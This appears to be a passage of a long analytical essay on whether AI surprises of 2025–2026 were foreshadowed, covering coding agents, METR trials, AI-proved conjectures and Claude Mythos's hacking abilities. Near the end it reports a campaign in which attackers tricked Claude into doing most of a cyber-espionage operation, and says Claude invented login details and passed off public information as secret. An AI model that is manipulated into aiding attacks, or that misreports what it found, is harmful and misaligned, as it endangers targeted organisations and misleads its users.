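Sceptics did have one strong piece of evidence, a randomised trial that METR itself ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models released about a year before Opus 4.5.

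The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it raised their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%. Even after finishing, they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Specialists' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists expecting a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers expecting 38%.

This surprise was in the opposite direction from those of 2026, and it is compatible with rising time horizons. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take people who have never seen the code before, and who are therefore slower than the developers who maintain it. METR warns that its two-hour tasks are best compared with two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer. It also scores most tasks automatically, and agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole result, as a project's maintainers would.

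METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a longer repeat of the trial, whose results came out the following February. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these numbers unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were presumably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial probably understated AI's effect.

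METR then tried a design in which no one had to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

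METR's 2025 trial was careful, and that autumn it was the best public evidence on how AI affected experienced programmers. But the tools it tested were already old by then, and METR's other measurements showed how quickly such tools were changing.

### Revenue

Customers' spending showed that the agents were useful. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $110 billion in December 2026, 3.6 times the $30.5 billion of a year earlier. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it would be above $300 billion. She and most other respondents had badly underestimated revenue in the survey for 2025.

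By May, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, more than the three companies combined had been earning in December. Wiblin calculated that it had been growing at a rate of 85-fold a year, which would make it equal to the world's output in early 2028. He offered this as a warning about short-term trends, and growth did slow. Fortune reported in November that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter, after rising 144% the quarter before. If growth continued at 47% a quarter, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone would still reach $114 billion in December, slightly above Cotra's median for all three companies.

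The price of computing rose too. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip, which dates from 2022, cost 50% more by July than in December, although far better chips were available and the world's supply of computing power was roughly tripling every year. Wiblin attributes this to AI's usefulness growing even faster than the supply of chips.

### Steady progress or a real acceleration?

One explanation for the jump in December 2025 is that agents had been improving steadily and became good enough to be worth using. Suppose that it takes an hour to explain a task to an agent and check the result, and that the programmer does the job by hand if the agent fails. For an agent with a 50% chance of success on a task of T hours, the average time saved is:

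0.5 × T − 1 hours

If we assume that delegating a task takes an hour of overhead, delegating one as long as GPT-5's horizon saves about nine minutes, which is hardly worth the trouble. Delegating one as long as Opus 4.5's horizon saves about 85 minutes. The time saved grew about tenfold even though the horizon only roughly doubled. Any fixed overhead produces the same kind of jump, which would also explain why Karpathy could sensibly dismiss agents in October and depend on them in December.

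A similar effect occurs within each task. Wiblin suggests that agents became less likely to make a mistake at any one step of a long chain. If each step independently fails 1% of the time, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138 steps.

Agents can also correct their own mistakes when a task is easy to check, because they can write tests and keep revising until the code passes. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that horizons on such tasks were about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt, who wrote it, had expected them to be only four times longer. He had allowed for companies finding these tasks easier to train on, but not for how much agents would gain from checking their own work. His probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end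 of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%.

Good evidence also supports the other explanation, that progress itself had sped up. The doubling time for AI time horizons fell from seven months to about four during 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, for AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizons grew faster after 2024 even though each doubling had become harder. But this acceleration was already visible when GPT-5 came out, so it can't explain the sudden change of opinion that December.

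A second acceleration may have begun around October 2025, as companies started using AI to develop AI. METR investigated this inside Anthropic a year later. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR credited most of the gain to AI. Outsiders can't check that judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

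If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of the researchers' work, and they would have to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra puts the present figure at around ten, because new ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, but METR's 2025 trial is a reason to treat such reports with caution, since developers in the trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Cotra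 works at METR but did not see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

A single large model may account for part of the doubling. Wiblin noted in July that Mythos had brought six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and that progress had then returned to its earlier rate for the next two months. He thought the model's size could explain the jump. In November, with more data, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted METR's graph well. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes part of the faster progress to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, which let the same amount of research improve AI more.

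AI's help with research is unlikely to explain the change in December, because agents that could help much arrived only then. The timing better fits agents crossing a threshold of usefulness after more than a year of rapid improvement. Research sped up by AI may explain why horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months in 2026.

Agents have improved much less at work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Hong (2026) tried six models in November on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An AI agent has managed a café in Stockholm since the spring. The café opened and served coffee, but its bank balance fell from $18,000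 to $2,000 in two months, and the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such gaps undermine the time-horizon trend. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI, and compares 80% horizons on that work with an extrapolation of METR's results. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, while OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes, or 133 times smaller. The gap is too large to ignore, although some of it may come from requests that nobody could have completed, since a few of these are enough to lower an 80% horizon substantially.

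Public evidence foreshadowed the progress of 2026 on METR's measure. Extrapolating from GPT-5's August 2025 result with Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time would have predicted a horizon of about 25 hours for METR's November 2026 update. The result was around 40 hours, which that trend would have reached about three months later. The long-run trend would have predicted 11 hours. The agents' sudden usefulness was only partly foreshadowed, because the horizons did not show how long a task agents had to be able to complete before programmers would hand over their work.

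## Why did AI proofs of famous conjectures come as a shock?

Coding agents improved fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, and mathematical proof can be such a task. A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, either passes the checking program or fails. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day the code had passed the checks of the organisations responsible for Lean.

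The proof astonished most mathematicians and forecasters, although AI had been solving harder and harder problems in public for more than two years.

### From contest problems to open ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and the systems took up to three days on a single problem. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each reached the gold-medal standard by solving five problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

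After the near miss of 2024, gold in 2025 was not much of a surprise to people who followed the subject. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) shows that in early July 2025 the site's forecasters expected a publicly available language model to win gold by January 2026. Since the olympiad takes place once a year, their forecast implied close to even odds of gold at the contest about to begin. The superforecasters who put the chance of gold at 2.3% had answered in 2022, before the near miss.

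Early in 2022, two well-known AI thinkers had also estimated the chance that AI would reach olympiad gold by 2025. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, put it below 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades and expected more abrupt progress, put it at 16% or higher. Both therefore allowed that failure might be much more likely. The result carried at least 3.6 bits of surprisal under Christiano's forecast and at most 2.6 under Yudkowsky's. A gap of about one bit is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's general view. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to AI solving the contest's hardest problem, usually the sixth, which neither company's model solved.

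AI's olympiad gold medals left room for doubt about whether it could do research mathematics. Every olympiad problem has a fairly short solution that its setters already know, whereas an open problem may need ideas that nobody has had. But a University of Cambridge notice for a January 2026 seminar described Aristotle, a system that learned by trial and error on Lean proofs. It had reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad problems, and mathematicians had since used it to solve open problems.

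On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a much better-known problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. According to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), he offered $300 for a proof or disproof and raised the prize to $500 in 1995. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the model's solution "spectacular". The result made it hard to maintain that AI could only solve problems people had already solved.

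A sceptic could still point out that a disproof may need only one clever example, and that computers are good at searching for them. The next result was also a counterexample. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. In August he announced that, again with Claude's help, he had shown that the six-dimensional sphere has a geometric structure that mathematicians had sought for decades.

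Then, on 8 September, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, so two companies' systems could evidently do work at this level. Even here, the AI had found an exceptional case, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many cases, and searching for an example could only have disproved it.

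OpenAI's next announcement removed most of that objection. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, nearly all produced from a simple prompt. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that month that the company had tried about 4,000 problems. The model solved or advanced about 370 of them, or 9%, with almost no human guidance, which suggested that many of the others might be solved with more effort. One manuscript proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

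### What the October result showed

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The Riemann hypothesis is that the count of primes stays very close to what this rule predicts. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this means the count up to x is off by at most about √x, roughly as if each number had been prime by independent chance.

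Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. Apart from some trivial cases, the points where it equals zero should all lie on one straight line, the critical line. If none of them is further than d from the line, then, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly:

error in the count of primes up to x ≤ x^(1/2 + d)

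Until October, mathematicians knew only that d was at most 1/2, which allows an error of up to x and so rules out very little, although other methods gave somewhat better limits. OpenAI's model proved that d is at most 3/8, and under the full hypothesis it is zero. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. October's result limits the error in that count to around 10⁷⁰, and the full hypothesis would limit it to around 10⁴⁰.

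Experts had long expected that any proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts, but the AI proof combined existing ideas in a way nobody had noticed. Although the result is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority" of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from it (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

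That should have shortened people's forecasts, because the supposed need for new concepts was a main reason for expecting a long wait. In March, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said that a proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. October's proof showed that AI could find such connections on this very problem.

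It was still reasonable to expect a long wait between 3/8 and zero, because a partial result often comes from a method that cannot produce a stronger one. In 2013, for example, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Other mathematicians cut that distance to 246 within a year, but for at least a decade afterwards nobody reduced it further towards the conjectured 2.

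### The forecasts on record

Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that only days before Alpöge's announcement, the central Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035, and that Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus date had been in the 2040s in July. He also reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a proof a 0.05% chance within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

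Dates and probabilities are easier to compare if we assume that a proof is equally likely in every year until it arrives. If the median is nine years away, the yearly chance p must satisfy:

(1 − p)⁹ = 0.5

This gives p = 7.4% a year, or about 0.15% for any given week. The table uses the same assumption for the other forecasts and treats Tao's date as a median.

| Forecast | When | What it said | Implied chance in any 40 days |
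|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2025 | December 2059 | 0.2% |
| Small play-money market | February 2026 | 25% by 2028 | 1.1–1.7% |
| Tao | October 2026 | 2050 | 0.3% |
| Metaculus | November 2026 | 2035 | 0.8% |
| Claude | November 2026 | 0.05% in 40 days | 0.05% |

The first row comes from a list of related forecasts beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question by the Metaculus user isinlor (2020). The second comes from *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a market by Mantic. That market did best, and it put most of its 25% on people and AI working together, which is what happened. But it was so small that its success may well have been luck.

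The Metaculus crowd gave a 0.15% chance to a proof in the week of 20 November, which amounts to 9.4 bits of surprisal. Any forecast looks poor when scored on a single week. A much bolder forecaster, whose median was a proof within a year, would have given that week 1.3%, or 6.2 bits, only 3.2 bits better than the crowd.

Claude's forecast is harder to excuse. At a constant rate, a 0.05% chance in 40 days implies a median wait of about 150 years for a proof. Mowshowitz reports that when Claude reviewed its mistakes, it said the largest was not considering that the proof might already exist. The person asking had already seen the news, and the odd 40-day window was a clue to that.

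Forecasts for the end of the year are a fairer test. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by then. People had solved one of the seven in 26 years, which implies about a 1% chance in any three months. AI had solved one within 16 weeks of the unit distance result, which implies a 56% chance. One success is far too few to establish a rate, and the five remaining problems might have been harder than Navier–Stokes, so 10% was defensible and certainly better than an estimate based on the human record alone.

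A year earlier, experts' forecasts had stayed much closer to that record. In the study by Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. At the human rate of about one solution every 25 years, the chance of a solution in that period would have been 45%. When the interviewer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* introduced the same question, the only available starting point was that one of the seven problems had been solved.

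### Old forecasts in a crowd's median

Part of the Metaculus error arises because many users enter a date and never update it. Suppose 60 of 100 equally weighted forecasters last visited years ago and all chose dates after 2040. The median will stay after 2040 even if the other 40 become certain of a proof next month. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Mowshowitz therefore assumes that the crowd's real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

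Another Metaculus question shows that a neglected forecast can be slow to reflect new evidence. In *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), users predicted when AI would settle a Millennium problem without human help and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, their median was December 2033. By June 2026, after the olympiad golds and the unit distance result, the median was two years later, in December 2035, and the forecast chance of success before 2030 had dropped from 39% to 27%. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes less than three months later. Only 17 people had made a forecast by June 2026, three more than in January 2025, so a few newcomers could easily have moved the median.

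The median forecast on the Riemann question did respond to events, moving from 2059 to 2035 in a single year. A forecaster who notices that a crowd keeps moving in one direction can do better than the crowd by predicting its next move. But even an ideal forecaster would have chosen an earlier date after each of 2026's results.

Recent forecasts were also cautious, so outdated ones do not explain the whole error. Tao gave his date in the same autumn that AI proved the weaker hypothesis. Williams notes that prediction markets, whose traders have a reason to follow the news, also gave low odds to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

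### Who expected it

A few people did expect a proof soon. One regular commenter on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog had bet another reader a penny that somebody would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027, and said after the announcement that nobody had believed the prediction. The bet is a recorded forecast, but it gave no probability, and the stake was too small to show much confidence.

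Aaronson had been more cautious. At dinner the night before the announcement, someone suggested to him that an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one could no longer be sure of that, and cited the October result. This account is a recollection from the next day, but his reasoning relied on the right evidence.

Others had warned about what such a proof would mean without predicting when it would come. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, the MIT number theorist Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". Even suggesting that AI might prove it could attract ridicule. In September 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting such a proof as an ambition.

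### How much could an outsider have known?

Alpöge's announcement included a dated account of how the proof came about. It begins with OpenAI publishing a result called the Stepanov determinant on 6 October and ends with the proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November. A decisive lead was therefore public for almost six weeks before anyone had a proof.

The lead is named after an argument about a related problem, a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Mathematicians proved that version long ago. Sergei Stepanov's proof of it uses a function that equals zero several times over at the same point. Mathematicians can detect this property, called multiplicity, by differentiating the function. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in this way, so the argument had no obvious equivalent for them.

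Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", a standard technique for carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain needed about √X links, a length that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

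Any number theorist could have read OpenAI's result in October, but seeing that it could lead to a full proof was a large part of the discovery. Experts were busy trying to understand the weaker theorem, one of hundreds that appeared on the same day. In Wohlstetter's terms, the signal was public but surrounded by an unusual amount of noise, much of it other important results.

Outsiders also could not test the model that found the proof, because Anthropic had not released it. Their one glimpse of the company's internal work came in August, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had obtained a new result about the zeta function along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before.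 This was a fair account of the mathematics, but the important news for predicting timing was that a leading company had tried its best model on the problem and the model had produced something new. Lee Sedol had made a similar mistake when he judged AlphaGo by games that were five months old.

Results also depended on how people used the models. OpenAI had relied mostly on simple prompts for its October results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes Alpöge working with Claude through repeated attempts that relied heavily on his own expertise. A partial result from a simple prompt was therefore weak evidence of what an expert could achieve with a similar model.

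Nobody had the proof until four days before Alpöge announced it, and during those days only a small circle knew of it. An outsider in mid-October could reasonably have thought it likely that AI would settle another famous problem within a year, so public evidence foreshadowed the general trend. It pointed much less clearly to this problem and this month. If the superforecasters had divided their 10% evenly among the five remaining Millennium problems, the Riemann hypothesis would have received 2%. The proof was partly foreshadowed, because October's theorem had made an AI proof conceivable but hadn't shown how close it was.

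### Was the problem easier than people thought?

Some people responded to the shock by suggesting that the hypothesis must have been easier than it looked, and there is some evidence for this. The October proof needed no new concepts, and Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof greatly, perhaps immediately. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had meanwhile written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI. He says it is far from ready, but if he can complete it, he was also close to a proof.

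On the other hand, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that Alpöge's proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". The ideas may have existed for some time, spread across more specialities than one person could master. If so, the problem was much easier for a system trained on the whole literature than for any individual mathematician, and forecasters who reasoned from 167 years of human failure were relying on a poor measure of how hard it would be for AI.

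Nate Soares, who leads the research institute Yudkowsky founded, accepted that the problem may have been easier than expected. He replied that radically more efficient methods for building AI might then also be easier to find than expected. The analogy has some force because researchers can test such methods. But a computer can check a proof without running any experiments, whereas testing a new way to train AI may take weeks and a great deal of computing power. Williams thinks the ability to prove hard theorems may not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding.

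Yudkowsky argued that this result was stronger evidence than earlier ones. When AI solved other famous problems, a sceptic could say that companies had tried many and announced the ones that happened to suit AI. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody could have chosen it after the fact. This is a good answer, although people had named other problems too, as Scott Alexander did in 2019 when he used the P versus NP problem in a similar way. The more problems people name in advance, the less remarkable it is that AI solves one of them.

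### The swing on P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Most experts believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that the question would be resolved in 2072, though only 21 people had made forecasts. The week before the Riemann announcement, real-money traders gave about a 5% chance that someone would settle it before 2028, and within days that chance had risen above 50%.

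Mowshowitz called the rise from 5% to 50% an overreaction, though he also thought the old price had been too low. That rise moves the odds from 19 to 1 against to even, which is justified only by evidence 19 times as likely to appear if P versus NP will be solved before 2028 as if it won't. If the Riemann proof were five times as likely in that case, which is already strong evidence, the price should have risen to about 21%. From a starting price of 10%, it should have risen to about 36%.

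The new prices were also hard to reconcile with one another. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified solution in the 37 days left in 2026. At a constant rate, that would compound to about 85% by the end of 2027, far above the price for that date. The prices were consistent only if traders thought an announcement was unusually likely within weeks. They may have been responding to rumours. The writer Patrick McKenzie, who drew attention to the price, said he had stayed out of the market partly because he had no better "whisper network" than other buyers. Mowshowitz thought the odds for 2029 and later were too low, so traders may have raised the near-term odds too much and the later odds too little.

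The two problems also differ in what earlier work had established. Before Alpöge's proof, the Riemann hypothesis had a proven counterpart for polynomials and a new partial result on the problem itself. For P versus NP, complexity theorists had shown years earlier that several broad families of proof techniques cannot settle the question. An AI system might find a way around those barriers, but the Riemann proof is only indirect evidence that one will do so before 2028.

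## Were governments warned about AI hacking before Claude Mythos?

The skills that help an AI model write software also help it find mistakes in other people's software. Some of these mistakes are vulnerabilities, which let an intruder crash a system, steal data or take control. Specialists call a vulnerability a *zero-day* if the software's developers don't know about it.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so they could fix their systems before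 similar models spread. It warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

### Who was surprised

Financial officials reacted most visibly. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks to a meeting in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they arranged it at short notice, and that the Bank of Canada met Canadian banks that Friday, 10 April. On 12 April Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned that the global monetary system was not ready for the risks from AI, according to AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026).

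Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, came closest to admitting surprise. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes a talk he gave in New York on 14 April. He said people could have thought the events in the Gulf were the latest challenge until they woke to the news that Anthropic might be able to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He thought the news had come "last Friday", which was three days after the announcement and the day Bloomberg reported the Washington meeting.

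Most policymakers had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt at the IMF and World Bank spring meetings that week, but many wanted to talk only about AI, The Irish Times reported in *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, did not think any governance framework existed for such models. Several European regulators complained that they could not judge the threat because they had no access to Mythos.

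American officials had more warning. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that Anthropic had told the US government about the model and its risks at least a month before. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 10 April that Anthropic would hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Officials may not have been surprised by the news, but his remark suggests they had not finished preparing for it.

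### What had been public

The British government had been measuring AI's hacking skills for more than two years. Its AI Security Institute began testing models in November 2023 and published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report found that the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of the tasks the institute rated as apprentice level, meaning suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025 the best models completed half of them, and one had become the first to complete an expert-level task. The length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling about every eight months. The government publicised these figures with a comment from its AI minister.

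Public benchmarks showed the same trend. On Cybench, for example, scores rose much more in 2025 than the median forecaster in AI Digest's survey had expected.

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group had tricked Claude into helping it attack about thirty organisations, including financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic was confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers got into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

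AI was also getting better at finding zero-days. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, dates the first one found by an AI model to 2024. For most of 2025, developers and researchers reported such finds in the single or double digits. According to Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Yoshua Bengio observed at the end of that year that advanced AI systems were discovering large numbers of zero-days for the first time. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity capability.

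Finally, on 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement of Mythos publicly accessible. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the draft's warning that Mythos was far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities, and its prediction of a wave of models that would exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond. The article made the announcement's main message public 12 days early.

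None of these warnings included a probability that AI would reach a particular ability by a particular date, so they can't be scored as forecasts. But a government body, two competing companies and Bengio all gave similar warnings.

### Was Mythos on trend?

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos soon after the announcement, and then tested a newer version. The table combines results from the Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

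| Test | Earlier models | Mythos, first version tested | Mythos, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks completed | None before April 2025 | 73% | Not reported |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 16 steps (Opus 4.6) | 22 steps | Not reported |
| Attempts that completed all 32 steps | None | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Attempts that completed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment | None | None | 3 of 10 |

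The Institute estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out soon after Mythos, also completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results were above the trend, but the trend was steeper than outsiders had been told. In February the Institute had estimated internally that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, rather than the public figure of eight. Over a year, the slower rate makes the tasks 2.8 times as long and the faster one 5.9 times. Outsiders did not have the internal estimate, but they had good reason to suspect a similar rate. Anthropic had written in November that cyber capabilities were doubling in six months, and METR's results on software tasks implied a doubling time of about four months.

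Mythos and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The Institute could not tell by how much, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos completed all of them every time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) avoided this problem by combining about fifteen benchmarks, some of them new and much harder. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. An official who extended the trend in March would therefore have expected a model like Mythos around November.

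Most of the benchmarks Epoch AI used measure how well a model can exploit a known vulnerability, which is a different skill from finding one. The public record was most misleading about exploitation. In March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared Opus 4.6 with Mythos on flaws already fixed in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had exploited them twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to exploit vulnerabilities. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which makes such jumps hard to anticipate from security tests alone.

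Public evidence therefore foreshadowed AI's ability to find large numbers of unknown flaws, which Opus 4.6 had already demonstrated in February. It only partly foreshadowed the jump in AI's ability to exploit them, which came about half a year earlier than the trend suggested.

### Why the warnings had little effect

Officials had some good reasons not to treat the test results as an emergency. When the Institute reported the first success at expert level, it also warned that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Its simulated networks had no human defenders, and it did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Even after Mythos, the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. But these limits cast more doubt on the level of the scores than on how fast they were rising. Between 2023 and 2026, the Institute repeatedly had to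 replace its tests with harder ones because models had caught up with them.

Many of the other warnings came from companies with something to sell. Anthropic's espionage report ended by advising security teams to use AI for defence, and its Mythos announcement included a price list. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its supply-chain risk label, which gave some in Washington another reason to distrust it. A senior European banker told the Financial Times at the IMF meetings that the threat was serious "if what they say is true". That caution was sensible for a company's unsupported claim, but the published figures of the Institute, which was not selling anything, supported much of what Anthropic was saying.

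Earlier alarms had also been followed by little harm. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but little of the harm it feared occurred. The espionage campaign had mostly failed. European bank supervisors had spent years preparing for attacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and studying the threat from quantum computers, so AI was one more threat among many. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, could fairly say that supervisors were "not starting from scratch".

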